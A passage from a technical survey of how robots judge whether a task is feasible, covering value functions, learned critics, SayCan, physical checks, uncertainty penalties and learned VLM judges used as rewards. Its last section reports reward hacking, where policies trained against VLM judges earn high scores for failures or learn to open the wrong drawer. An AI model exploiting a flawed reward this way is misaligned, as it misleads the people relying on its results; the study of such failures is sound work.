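where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. A value function, built on a small VLM, receives the robot's observations and the instruction and predicts the sum of the remaining rewards. For a run that will succeed, this sum is minus the number of steps left. Amin and colleagues rescale it to lie between −1 and 0.

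The value combines speed and success. Suppose the longest run of a task takes 1,000 steps and a failure counts as −1. If the robot always finishes a run in another 700 steps, the value is −0.7. If half the runs finish in 400 steps and the other half fail, the value is also $0.5 \times (-0.4) + 0.5 \times (-1) = -0.7$. Judging feasibility requires telling these two cases apart. The network predicts a probability for each of 201 ranges of value, and the probability near −1 could be used to estimate the chance of failure, but RECAP uses only the average.

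The value function then grades each stretch of a run by its advantage:

$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

If the value rises from −0.70 to −0.60 over 50 steps, the advantage is the gain of 0.10 minus a penalty of 0.05 for the steps, or 0.05. If the robot drops something and the value falls to −0.90 instead, the advantage is −0.25. During training, the policy receives a text label that marks the advantage as positive or negative, depending on a threshold for each task. Human corrections always get the positive label, on the assumption that the expert acted well. After training, the policy always receives the positive label. It can therefore learn from a failed pull on a pot without copying it, which ordinary imitation training cannot do.

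Amin and colleagues compared the final policies with the same model before it had learned from its own attempts:

- On espresso making and the folding of varied laundry, the number of successful runs per hour more than doubled, and the failure rate fell by about half.
- On box assembly, the number of successful runs per hour dropped after one round of attempts and was twice the original after two. Each round had 600 autonomous runs and 360 with corrections.
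- On T-shirts and shorts, it rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 runs without any human corrections.

Success rates reached 90% or more on all tasks except the varied laundry. These are strong results for tasks that take minutes and involve cloth, liquids and cardboard. Two other training methods did much worse on the T-shirt task with the same data, so the way RECAP uses the value function also matters.

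### What a low value means

RECAP's value function predicts how well the policies in its training data do, so a low value may only mean that those policies lack skill. For example, Amin and colleagues laid out a T-shirt in a position from which the earlier policy often failed to fold it with the collar up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. An accurate value function for the earlier policy would have given this starting position a low value, even though the same arms could do the task. Using that value to filter out infeasible goals would have removed one worth practising.

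Human help also affects the value function's estimates. If an operator rescues a run and it succeeds, the moments before the rescue are labelled as leading to success, even if the policy would have failed alone. The value function then overestimates the policy's chance of success but is a somewhat better guide to feasibility, because the rescue shows that the robot's arms can do the task. For the same reason, a low value is stronger evidence that a task is impossible if skilled operators have also tried it with that robot and failed.

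The experiments cannot show how the value function would treat impossible tasks, because the robots could physically do every task, and people had demonstrated them all beforehand. If a stockpot were too heavy for the arm, repeated failures would lower the value just as clumsy folding does, and the value alone would not show whether the task was impossible or poorly executed.

### Critics that have seen failures

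Failures also help train a critic that compares possible results. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM to look at two images and choose the one that shows more progress on a task. Some training pairs come from a single successful run, and the later image counts as better. Others show the same moment in a successful run and a failed run with the same starting position, and the image from the successful run counts as better. The shared starting position keeps the critic from confusing a bad action with a different layout of the table.

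This table shows average accuracy on eight simulated kitchen tasks, where guessing would score 50%:

| Critic | All objects | Objects not in its training data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3, without further training | 54.7% | – |
| ProgressLM | 61.0% | 59.9% |
| ROVER | 72.1% | – |
| Sudhakar and colleagues' critic, trained on successes only | 88.6% | 87.1% |
| The same critic, trained on successes and failures | 93.6% | 91.4% |

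Adding failures improved the critic's average accuracy by 5 points, but the effect was larger on pairs that contain a failure, where the success-only critic's accuracy dropped by 26%. A developer who tested that critic mainly on successful runs would have missed this drop. On recordings of real robots, the full method averaged 90%, compared with 62.9% for ROVER. It averaged 74% on six simulated tasks outside its training data, so part of what it learns carries over to new tasks, but much does not.

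Some of its labels must be wrong, because the pairs start at the first moment of each run, when the two images should look almost the same and neither run is ahead. Recording when each failure began would remove these errors.

To help a robot act, the system draws 100 action sequences from the policy and keeps five that differ widely. An action-conditioned video model predicts where each would lead, the critic compares the predicted final images in pairs, and the robot carries out the sequence with the most votes. On a real arm, the successes out of 50 attempts were:

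| Task | Policy alone | With the success-only critic | With the full critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack a cup on a block | 23 | – | 32 |
| Pick up a Lego brick | 11 | 12 | 16 |
| Put a Lego brick in a bowl | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The results all point the same way, but with 50 attempts per task, the differences on the Lego tasks could easily be due to chance. People also demonstrated the failures for these real tasks on purpose. Sudhakar and colleagues argue that a critic should learn from the ways its policy fails, and deliberate human failures may be different.

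In simulation, where the failures came from the policy itself, average success over 18 tasks rose from 43.6% to 49.5%. Twelve tasks improved, one stayed the same and five got worse. Success at turning on a kettle rose from 34.8% to 62.0%, but success at moving an object from the sink to the counter fell from 88.8% to 75.7%. The simulator showed the result of each candidate action, so errors by a video model cannot explain the declines.

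The number of recorded failures may be part of the explanation. Five tasks had fewer than 100 failures in the critic's data, and four of these got worse, compared with only one of the twelve tasks with more failures. However, the policy was already good at the tasks with few failures, so they had less room for improvement and a wrong vote could do more harm.

Like the planner in V-JEPA 2-AC, this critic always selects one of the candidate actions, even when none is feasible. Given five ways of pulling on a pot that is too heavy to move, it would choose the one with the best-looking grip. Its training pairs compare different behaviours in the same scene, which teaches it what good actions look like. To learn what a robot can do at all, a critic also needs pairs that show the same behaviour in different physical situations.

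### What a useful dataset must contain

A dataset for judging feasibility should include attempts that nobody expected to succeed, and the rule for choosing them shouldn't depend on hidden knowledge. The choice of scenes, robots and labels also matters.

Near misses help show where an action stops being feasible. If an arm has only tried pots of 1 kg and 10 kg, lifting the first and failing with the second, its limit could be anywhere between them. Attempts at 2.5, 3 and 3.5 kg would show where success becomes unreliable. Small differences in position matter too. Sudhakar and colleagues give the example of a gripper 1 mm out of place, an error that is easy to overlook but ruins the attempt. Results vary near the limit, so each condition needs repeated attempts. Twenty attempts at a lift that works half the time give an estimate of its success rate with a standard error of about 11 percentage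 points.

Matched scenes differ in only one physical property. For example, a robot could attempt the same lift, with the same grip, on two pots that are identical except for the amount of water in them. If all the heavy pots in a dataset are steel and all the light ones are enamel, a judge can get every answer right by looking at the material, but it will then reject an empty steel pot. Matched scenes make this shortcut useless. They also show which inputs the judge needs. If the pots have lids, photographs don't show the water, so the dataset should include motor torques or scale readings.

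A judge trained on data from a single arm may learn that no robot can lift a full stockpot, because nothing in the data connects the failures to that arm. The UR10e, with a light enough gripper, can lift a full pot that the Franka arm cannot. If both arms try it equally often and the judge doesn't receive the robot's identity or limits, its best estimate of the chance of success is 0.5 for each arm, which is wrong for both. RECAP's base model was trained on many kinds of robot, but the improvement experiments used one two-armed setup, so they don't test whether a value learned on one robot body holds for another.

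**Recorded causes of failure.** A label that only marks a run as failed mixes up at least five situations:

| What happened when the arm tried to lift the pot | What it suggests about feasibility |
|---|---|
| The gripper missed the handle | little, since a better policy might succeed |
| The grip held, the motors reached their torque limits and the pot stayed put | this arm probably cannot lift this pot from this posture |
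| The pot rose 20 cm and slipped | the pot is light enough, but the grip may not be good enough |
| Time ran out | the goal may be feasible with a larger $T$ |
| An operator stopped the run early | nothing, unless the operator noted why |

In RECAP's box assembly, most of the remaining failures were runs that ran out of time, which are little evidence of what the arms can do. If the cause of each failure were recorded, developers could train a judge to predict each kind separately. The judge could then recommend practice if the robot missed a handle, or a stronger arm if it reached a torque limit.

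Some causes of failure are easy to record automatically, because the robot already measures its joint positions and may measure its torques. Others require a person to review the video, and both methods may miss friction or a loose handle. Collecting this data on a real robot is slow and sometimes risky, especially near the arm's limits. Simulators can supply many more attempts, as they did for Yoon and colleagues' obstacle-pushing robot, and make it easy to change one physical property at a time. Real attempts are still needed to check that a simulated limit matches the actual one.

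## Adding explicit physical checks and measurements to a learned judge

A robot arm's datasheet lists its payload and reach, and a robot can weigh a pot before trying to lift it. If a separate program or sensor supplies such facts, the learned judge does not have to infer them from recorded attempts. SayCan (2022) is the best-known early system with a separate feasibility check, although that check was itself learned.

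### Usefulness times the chance of success

SayCan, which *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* introduced, controlled a mobile robot with one arm in an office kitchen. The robot had a library of short skills such as "find a sponge". For each skill $k$, the language model PaLM supplied $p(k \mid i)$, the probability that the skill's description is the right next step for instruction $i$. A value function supplied the probability that the skill would succeed from the current state $s$. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product,

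$$k^* = \arg\max_k\; p(k \mid i)\; p(\text{success} \mid s, k)$$

and repeated this until "done" had the highest score. The product is proportional to the chance that the skill advances the instruction, provided that a failed skill contributes nothing.

SayCan trains its value function by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected reward is the probability of success.

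Suppose someone has spilled a drink and there is no sponge in view. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Skill | Language model | Value function | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Open the drawer | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Find a sponge | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

With the language model alone, the robot would try to grasp a sponge that isn't there. Multiplying the model's scores by the value function reverses the ranking of the three skills, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

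The team tested the system on 101 instructions, and human raters judged whether each plan could achieve its instruction:

| Instructions | Correct plans with the value function | Correct plans without it |
|---|---|---|
| All 101 | 84% | 67% |
| 11 that depend on the current state of the robot and kitchen | 64% | 18% |
| 15 that spell out what to do | 93% | 93% |

The value function helped most where the right step depended on the scene. With it, the robot completed 74% of the instructions in a mock kitchen and 60% in a real one. The main results cover only the plans for the version without the value function, so they don't show how many more tasks the robot completed because of it. PaLM is also far weaker than current models, and a 2026 model that could see the kitchen would probably make fewer of the mistakes that the value function corrected.

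About 35% of SayCan's errors came from the value function, possibly because SayCan trained its most successful skills by imitation but its value functions by reinforcement learning, largely in simulation. The value estimate could therefore describe a different policy from the one that moved the arm. A low value could also mean only that the policy lacked practice, as with RECAP's value function.

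The robot also often failed to carry out correct plans. When the team added skills for handling drawers, all 21 test plans were correct, but the robot completed only 33% of them.

### Limits that a program can calculate

A program can do some physical checks without a learned sense of physics by calculating the answer from the robot's specifications and a description of the scene.

| Check | What it asks | What it must be told | What happens if that is wrong |
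|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Do any permitted joint angles bring the gripper to the target pose? | where the target is relative to the arm's base | a shelf just out of reach passes if the camera places it 5 cm too close |
| Payload | Do the load and the joint torques stay within their limits during the lift? | the object's mass and centre of mass | a full pot passes if the program assumes it is empty |
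| Collision | Does the arm or its load hit anything on the way? | the shape and position of everything near the path | the arm hits a kettle that the camera could not see |
| Grasp | Do the fingers fit around the handle, and can they hold it? | the handle's shape, its friction and the object's mass | a greasy handle passes as a dry one and slips |

The grasp check shows how much can depend on one hidden property. If two fingers each press on a handle with force $N$, friction can hold an object of mass $m$ only if

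$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². With 40 newtons per finger and a dry handle ($\mu = 0.5$), the grip can hold about 4 kg. If grease lowers $\mu$ to 0.1, it can hold only 0.8 kg, and even the empty stockpot, which weighs about 1.5 kg, slips.

If a physical check uses correct inputs, an action that fails it is infeasible, however ordinary the request sounds. The rejection may apply only to one method, such as lifting the full pot in one go. Passing a check proves much less, because the action can still fail for a reason nobody checked. The checks therefore set an upper bound on feasibility, while a policy's measured success rate sets a lower bound.

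A program can also work with a range instead of one uncertain number. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026) describes methods that calculate every state a robot could enter while following a plan, including versions for arms with uncertain mass and inertia. The program rejects the plan if the robot would touch an obstacle in any of those states. Checking every possible state makes accepted plans safer, but it also rules out some safe plans. A similar payload check would reject every covered stockpot that could weigh anywhere from 1.5 to 9.5 kg, including the empty ones.

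PhysVLM gives a VLM a second input, a map of where in the scene the arm can reach. One can compute such a map by locating each visible point with a depth camera and checking whether the arm can get there. With the map, a VLM can take reach into account while it plans, for example by suggesting that someone move the pot closer first. The map will be wrong if the depth readings or the assumed camera position are wrong, and it contains no information about weight. The VLM may also misread a correct map, so it is better to take a simple yes or no about reach directly from the reach calculation.

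### Checking a whole plan before moving

SayCan scores only the next skill, and a skill can succeed in a way that makes a later one impossible. *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to put an out-of-reach object on a rack. The robot must pick up a hook, pull the object closer, then pick up the object and place it. Where the robot grips the hook determines whether the pull will work.

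Text2Motion uses a language model to propose skills, and a learned dynamics model for each skill to predict the state that it leaves behind. It then searches for the grasp positions, pulling distances and other parameters $a_1, \dots, a_H$ that maximise the plan's estimated chance of success,

$$\prod_{t=1}^{H} Q_t(s_t, a_t)$$

where $Q_t$ is the learned probability that skill $t$ succeeds from the predicted state $s_t$.

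Suppose, using invented numbers, that gripping the hook in the middle works 95% of the time but leaves too little of the hook free for the pull, which then works 30% of the time. Gripping it at the end works 85% of the time, and the pull then works 90% of the time. If the last two steps each succeed 90% of the time, the whole plan has a 23% chance of success with the middle grip and a 62% chance with the end grip. A robot that considered only the next step would choose the middle grip, because that grip is more likely to work.

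A plan can also be very likely to execute successfully and still not do what the person asked, for example by moving one dish to the sink when the instruction was to move them all. Text2Motion therefore has the language model translate the instruction into conditions on the objects and accepts a plan only if a predicted state meets them.

On a set of tabletop tasks, Text2Motion succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 13% for earlier language-based planners. The tasks suit Text2Motion because Lin and colleagues were studying problems whose steps depend on each other, which SayCan was not designed for.

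The method needs a separate perception system to supply the relevant objects and their positions. If that system misses an obstacle, the whole plan may be based on an inaccurate scene. Errors in the $Q$ values also compound across steps. If the model estimates a 0.9 chance of success for each of five steps but the true chance is 0.8, it gives the plan a 59% chance of success when the true figure is 33%. The search makes this worse because it favours parameters whose chance of success the model overestimates.

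### Measuring what the camera cannot show

If two closed boxes look identical but differ in weight, no judge working from a photograph can tell which is heavier with more than 50% accuracy, but a single reading from a scale can tell them apart. A robot without a scale can estimate a box's weight by lifting it with its arm.

For the covered stockpot, the arm could pull gently upwards on one handle. The pot starts to tip about its opposite lower edge when the torque from the arm exceeds the torque from the pot's weight. If the handle is at the rim and the centre of mass is in the middle, this happens at a force of

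$$F = \frac{mg}{2}$$

An arm that can lift 3 kg can therefore limit its pull to 14.7 newtons. If the pot tips, it weighs less than 3 kg and the arm can lift it. If it doesn't tip, it is probably too heavy. The test never loads the arm with more than half its rated payload, even if the pot is full.

A sideways push is harder to interpret because the force needed to start an object sliding is $\mu mg$, which depends on both mass and friction. A 2 kg pot on a rough surface ($\mu = 0.5$) and a 10 kg pot on a slippery one ($\mu = 0.1$) both start to slide at about 9.8 newtons. To separate the two, the robot can push a sliding pot with two different forces and measure its acceleration each time. Friction cancels out, which leaves

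$$m = \frac{F_2 - F_1}{a_2 - a_1}$$

Touch sensors in the fingertips can detect a slip as it begins, before a camera would show the pot falling. A force sensor at the wrist measures the pot's weight only after the arm has lifted it off the stove.

Such tests can save much more time than they take. Suppose half the covered pots are too heavy and each failed lift wastes five minutes. Lifting without testing then wastes two and a half minutes per pot on average, while a test pull takes ten seconds. To learn from such tests, the judge needs the readings as inputs both in training and in use.

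### Touch as a check on generated training data

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTouch*, use touch to filter artificial demonstrations. Their world model starts from camera images and an instruction, and generates video together with the matching deformation of two fingertip sensors. A verifier then applies visual and tactile checks:

- A VLM fine-tuned on about 900 labelled videos looks for visual errors, such as an object moving without a plausible cause, and for departures from the instruction.
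- Contact in the touch signal must begin and end when the wrist-camera video shows it.
- The touch signal must resemble real sensor readings, and its force must be plausible for the task.

Another model infers the robot actions in the accepted videos, and policies train on these together with real demonstrations. The team tested four policies on five real tasks, including picking up an egg and wiping a whiteboard, with 30 trials of each policy on each task.

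| Training data | Average success over four policies | Success of N0-VTLA, a policy with touch input |
|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 19.4% | 31.3% |
| Plus unfiltered generated ones | 22.9% | 33.3% |
| Plus generated ones that passed the visual check | – | 43.3% |
| Plus generated ones that passed both kinds of check | 33.8% | 51.7% |

Generated demonstrations helped much more after filtering. The evidence for the tactile checks is weaker. They account for only 8.4 points, which could be due to chance with 150 trials per condition. Most of this gain came from wiping the whiteboard, where success rose from 23.3% to 45.0%. That would make sense if contact matters most in wiping, but success at picking up a chip did not change.

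The checks also make many errors. In Wang and colleagues' test on 460 valid touch recordings and 460 deliberately corrupted ones, the tactile checks had a precision of 72.3% and a recall of 92.6%, which implies that they accepted about 35% of the corrupted recordings. The visual checker agreed with people on 74.9% of individual judgments, compared with 65.7% for GPT-6 Astra. A filter with such error rates can still improve a training set, because good examples make up a larger share of what remains.

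VeriTouch does not solve the problem of the covered pot, because a robot has to touch the pot to find out what it weighs, and VeriTouch generates its touch signals instead of measuring them with a sensor. The world model would have to estimate the weight from the pot's appearance, and the force check tests only whether the amount of force is plausible for the task.

### Making uncertainty count against an action

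If the robot cannot measure a property, the system can at least register that its prediction is uncertain. One way is to train several dynamics models on the same data from different random starting points. They tend to agree in familiar situations and to differ in unfamiliar ones. MOPO, a method from 2020 for training a policy inside learned models, subtracts a measure of uncertainty from the predicted reward:

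$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

The policy is trained on the score $\hat r - \lambda u$, where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ is its uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets how heavily uncertainty is penalized. Suppose lifting a strange-looking pot has a predicted reward of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.8, while ladling out the soup has a predicted reward of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, the scores are 0.2 and 0.6, so the policy learns to use the ladle. If $\lambda$ is too small, the policy favors actions whose rewards the models overestimate, and if it is too large, the policy avoids unfamiliar actions.

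One choice for $u$ is the disagreement between the models,

$$u(s,a) = \max_j \big\| \hat s'_j - \bar s' \big\|$$

where $\hat s'_j$ is the next state that model $j$ predicts and $\bar s'$ is the average over all the models. This registers a lack of data but may miss a hidden property. If the models have seen thousands of covered pots, half of them full, they may all predict the same even chance that the pot will rise. They then agree with each other although the result is as uncertain as a coin flip. MOPO's standard version avoids this because each model also predicts how widely the result may vary, and $u$ is the largest of these predicted spreads. Neither measure helps if all the models learned from the same biased recordings, such as those of a cook who nearly always chose empty pots.

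Latent safety filters, which Nakamura and colleagues developed, work while the robot is moving. As Wan and colleagues describe them, a classifier recognises failures, such as spilled soup, and a world model predicts how actions change the scene. The filter then works out from which states failure is still avoidable. In a simplified form, it calculates

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big\}$$

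where $z$ is the world model's summary of the scene, $f(z,a)$ is the summary it predicts after action $a$, and $\ell(z)$ is negative if $z$ is a failure. A negative $V$ means that every available course of action ends in failure. If the policy proposes an action that leads to such a state, the filter replaces it with a safer one.

Failure can become unavoidable before it is visible. Once a full pot has tipped far enough over the edge of a shelf, the arm cannot save it, even though no soup has spilled yet. A filter with only camera images cannot measure the pot's weight, so it may step in too late. Wan and colleagues mention follow-up work on such errors, including a version that avoids unfamiliar states. That version would be safer but would also stop the robot from trying feasible actions it has not done before.

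### Checking during execution

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysReflect-VLA*, combine a check before each short series of actions with another one afterwards. A VLA proposes several candidates. A forward model $\mathcal F$ predicts the state after an action, and an inverse model $\mathcal G$ tries to recover the action from the predicted change. For a single step, the inconsistency is

$$E(s,a) = \big\| a - \mathcal G\big(s, \mathcal F(s,a)\big) \big\|^2$$

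(leaving out a weight for each dimension of the action). The robot carries out the candidate with the lowest $E$. If $E$ is too high for all of them, the VLA generates new ones. After the action, the system compares the predicted state with the observed one. If they differ too much, another model writes a correction, such as advice to approach from another direction, and adds it to the instruction.

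On five real tasks, with 100 runs each, the method raised OpenVLA's average success from 74.2% to 79.6% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 82.0% to 85.0%. The first gain is only just larger than chance would easily explain, and chance could easily explain the second. Yang and colleagues call for larger tests with statistical confidence analysis. Their training also adjusts the VLA, so the checks during execution may not account for all of the improvement.

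They also removed parts of the method with OpenVLA:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA alone | 74.2% |
| Correction only, without the consistency check | 75.6% |
| Consistency check only, without correction | 77.0% |
| Both, but without training the two models to be consistent with each other | 70.2% |
| Full method | 79.6% |

The version without consistency training did worse than a system with no check. An unreliable check can reject good actions and select bad ones, so developers should test a check's effect on the whole system before relying on it.

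A low $E$ shows that two learned models agree, but the action may still be infeasible. Lifting the full stockpot would probably pass, as it would with World Action Verifier's two checks. The comparison after the attempt would catch the error, because the pot would still be on the stove, but the method responds by trying again with new advice. If the pot is too heavy, the robot also needs a way to stop and report the problem.

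### Which errors each addition removes

| Addition | Errors it removes | Errors it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned value function | choosing skills that usually fail in scenes like this one | hidden properties, effects on later steps | many labelled attempts |
| Calculated limits | requests beyond the robot's known limits | wrong or missing facts about the scene | accurate positions, shapes and weights |
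| Whole-plan check | early steps that spoil later ones | errors in the estimates, which multiply | a dynamics model for each skill, planning time |
| Test pull or force reading | confusing objects that look alike | properties that the test does not affect | robot time and some risk |
| Checks on generated video and touch | many demonstrations with impossible or mistimed contact | about a third of the corrupted touch signals | touch sensors and labelled examples |
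| Penalty for uncertainty | overconfidence in unfamiliar situations | mistakes that all the models share | several models, less exploration |
| Latent safety filter | actions that make a failure unavoidable | failures that the classifier or world model misses | examples of failures, a world model |
| Comparison after acting | repeating an action that has just failed | the first failure | at least one failed attempt |

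Wan and colleagues compared about 150 ways of checking robot behaviour and found that checks that take little effort and give early, frequent verdicts generally reveal less about whether the robot did its task. A payload calculation seems to be an exception, since it takes almost no effort and can be decisive. But it requires the pot's weight, and most of the effort goes into getting that.

For the stockpot, it makes sense to start with the reach calculation, which can settle the matter before the robot moves. A test pull is worthwhile only if the shelf is within reach and the weight is still unknown. The learned judge can then estimate the remaining risk, with the measured weight among its inputs. If $c_j$ is 1 when the request passes check $j$ and 0 when it fails, the combined estimate is

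$$\hat p = \Big(\prod_j c_j\Big)\; p(\text{success} \mid \text{image}, \text{measurements})$$

Multiplying the learned judge's score by pass/fail checks has the same form as SayCan's product, so one failed check sets the result to zero. If each of four checks wrongly rejects 5% of feasible requests, and their errors are independent, the robot rejects about 19% of feasible requests. It is safer to give a zero only to clear violations, such as a 9.5 kg load on an arm rated for 3 kg, and to pass borderline readings to the learned judge as numbers.

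## What happens when a policy is trained against the judgment

A combined estimate $\hat p$ that is right nine times out of ten can still be a poor reward. During training, a policy repeats whatever behaviour was rewarded, including behaviour that the judge wrongly accepted, so those mistakes become more common.

### Rare successes and profitable errors

Consider a judge of finished attempts that accepts 90% of real successes and 10% of failures. A policy that is just learning to put pots on a shelf makes 1,000 attempts, and 5% of them succeed:

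| | Attempts | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 45 |
| Failures | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 |

Only 45 of the 140 rewarded attempts (32%) are real successes. The judge's overall accuracy is 90%, lower than the 95% it would get by rejecting every attempt. With a policy that succeeds half the time, the same judge would reward 450 real successes and only 50 failures, so false positives matter most early in training, when the policy rarely succeeds.

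These errors would not necessarily ruin the training. If the judge made them at random, whatever the policy did, a policy with success rate $p$ would earn an average reward of

$$0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8\,p$$

which still rises with $p$. Learning would be slower, but the best policy would still be the one that succeeds most often.

Real judges' errors depend on what the robot does. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of successes and 95% of the failures in which the gripper blocks the camera's view of the pot. A policy that always fails this way earns an average reward of 0.95 per attempt, while one that always succeeds earns 0.9.

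Such behaviour can be too rare at first for a test of the judge to reveal it. If one attempt in 1,000 fools the judge, a test on 100 attempts has only a 10% chance of including such a case. For 1,000 independent attempts, the chance is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

and for 5,000 it is over 99%. Attempts in training are not independent, which makes matters worse, because a policy that has found a profitable mistake will make it more often.

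### Whether more accurate judges train better policies

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) measured how well 22 VLMs grade videos of robots. Each model was given an instruction and a video, and graded the result from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete). People had checked the correct grades for all 2,831 test episodes. GPT-5 was off by 0.81 grades on average, Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 by 0.91. RoboReward 8B, which Lee and colleagues trained for this task, had the lowest error at 0.67.

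A model's average error doesn't show how often it accepts a failed attempt as a success. Wan and colleagues point out that the frontier models in this study made serious false-positive errors on tasks that people find easy to judge, including accepting a failed attempt to open a drawer.

Most of RoboReward's training videos came from successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues created failures from them. They gave some videos a different instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot counted as failing to put it on a shelf. They also cut videos short before the task was complete. Without these artificial failures, the average error of a smaller version rose from 0.85 to 1.45. However, changing the instruction does not teach a judge what an arm cannot lift, and neither do the false premises used to teach VLAs to refuse.

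Lee and colleagues then used different judges as rewards. On three simulated tasks, the judges' accuracy on held-out recordings correlated with the success of the policies they trained at 0.83. They also trained policies on a real arm, starting from one that had already learned from demonstrations:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 5% | 10% |
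| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gaps between RoboReward and the human rewards could be due to chance. RoboReward's advantage over Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on the monkey task is harder to attribute to chance.

More accurate judges seem to train better policies on average, but this correlation doesn't make accuracy a sufficient test of a judge. The simulated judges were mostly versions of one model from different stages of its training, and they may have differed more in overall skill than in which failures they would score as successes.

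### A judge as the only reward

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested judges under much harder conditions in *SOLE-R1*. The robot started with random movements, had no demonstrations or success signal, and received reward only from the judge. SOLE-R1, an 8-billion-parameter VLM, looks at recent video frames, writes down what has changed, and estimates progress on a scale from −100 to 100. The policy receives this estimate as its reward.

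The tests covered 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real robot. Policies reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1 as the reward, on 7 with GPT-5, and on 5 with Gemini. With RoboReward and two other specialised judges, policies exceeded 40% success on four tasks in one simulator, but success was close to zero elsewhere.

RoboReward did poorly here, although it had worked well on the real arm. Two likely reasons are that it was designed to give one grade at the end of an episode, and that a robot moving at random fails in ways that seldom appear in recordings of demonstrations or trained policies. A judge's accuracy is therefore little guide to its value as a reward unless the test includes the failures of the policy it will train.

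Schroeder and colleagues compared each judge's progress scores with the true progress of the policy trained on them. When policies trained with GPT-5 or Gemini failed, the scores were mostly high even though the policy had achieved almost nothing, which is reward hacking. SOLE-R1 usually gave accurately low scores when its policies failed, but the scores were too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from.

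The researchers also reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause. These were three of the categories:

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Could not tell the object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% |

The 100 rollouts are the total across all judges, so each column is based on few cases, but the difference in the top row is large. The general models sometimes counted an object as lifted when the view was blocked, or as grasped when the gripper was only near it.

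SOLE-R1's training data probably explain part of its resistance to exploitation. The simulated demonstrations included random movements, inserted to produce actual failures and recoveries. A version trained without these failures was easier to exploit, even though its data still included demonstrations with some segments reversed. Removing the written reasoning, by contrast, mainly made the reward too weak to learn from.

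SOLE-R1 typically fails by withholding reward, which is less harmful for a feasibility reward than rewarding failures. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) gives a clear example of rewarding failures in a simulated assembly task, where the reward from a VLM rose during training although the policy never completed the task.

### When success and a mistake rise together

A developer who measures true success would notice that something was wrong in that assembly task. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a case where this check fails. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They then trained a policy against several rewards, using 5,040 attempts per training run. At the start, the policy opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening the upper one in 14.1%. Training changed these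 rates as follows:

| Reward | Correct drawer (points) | Wrong drawer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, a learned judge | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True result from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Policies trained with either learned judge succeeded more often but also opened the wrong drawer more often. They behaved similarly on a real Franka Research 3 arm, without further training. There, the original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials, the policies trained with Robometer in 24.2%, and those trained on the true result in 10.0%.

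Robometer had looked like a good judge beforehand. Its AUROC for separating successes from failures was 0.850. For separating successes from wrong-drawer failures it was only 0.539, barely better than guessing, but these made up just 17% of the failures. The overall figure is a weighted average:

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.85$$

In most of the other failures the robot made little progress, so they were easy to recognise.

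Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Many training methods penalise a policy for moving too far from where it started. If $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the original probability of a rollout $\tau$, $r(\tau)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all the rollouts it can replace. Robometer gave rollouts that opened the correct drawer an average score of 0.64, those that opened the wrong drawer 0.61, and all rollouts together 0.32. Opening the wrong drawer therefore became more common along with opening the correct one, even though it scored slightly lower, and the low-scoring failures became rarer.

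The formula fits the measured result quite well. With $\beta = 0.5$, chosen here to fit, and every attempt given the average score for its type, it predicts 30% correct and 23% wrong. Training produced about 27% and 25%. When the penalty is weak, the highest scores matter more than the averages. If mistakes get the highest scores, true success can fall, as happened in some of Luo and colleagues' other experiments.

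They also used the rule to predict that, in a stacking task, Robometer would encourage stacking the wrong cube in one arrangement but not in two others. After training, the share of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the first arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two. The rule needs only 120 to 512 attempts by the untrained policy, each labelled as a success, the mistake in question or another failure. Its prediction was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

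Opening the wrong drawer is feasible, so this was a mistake about the goal. But the same thing could easily happen with an infeasible request. Suppose a full stockpot and an empty one are on the stove, and someone tells the Franka arm to put the full one, which is too heavy for it to lift, on the shelf. If the judge rewards any pot on the shelf, the policy will learn to move the empty one. All the reward for completing the task would then come from false successes, because the arm can't do what was asked.

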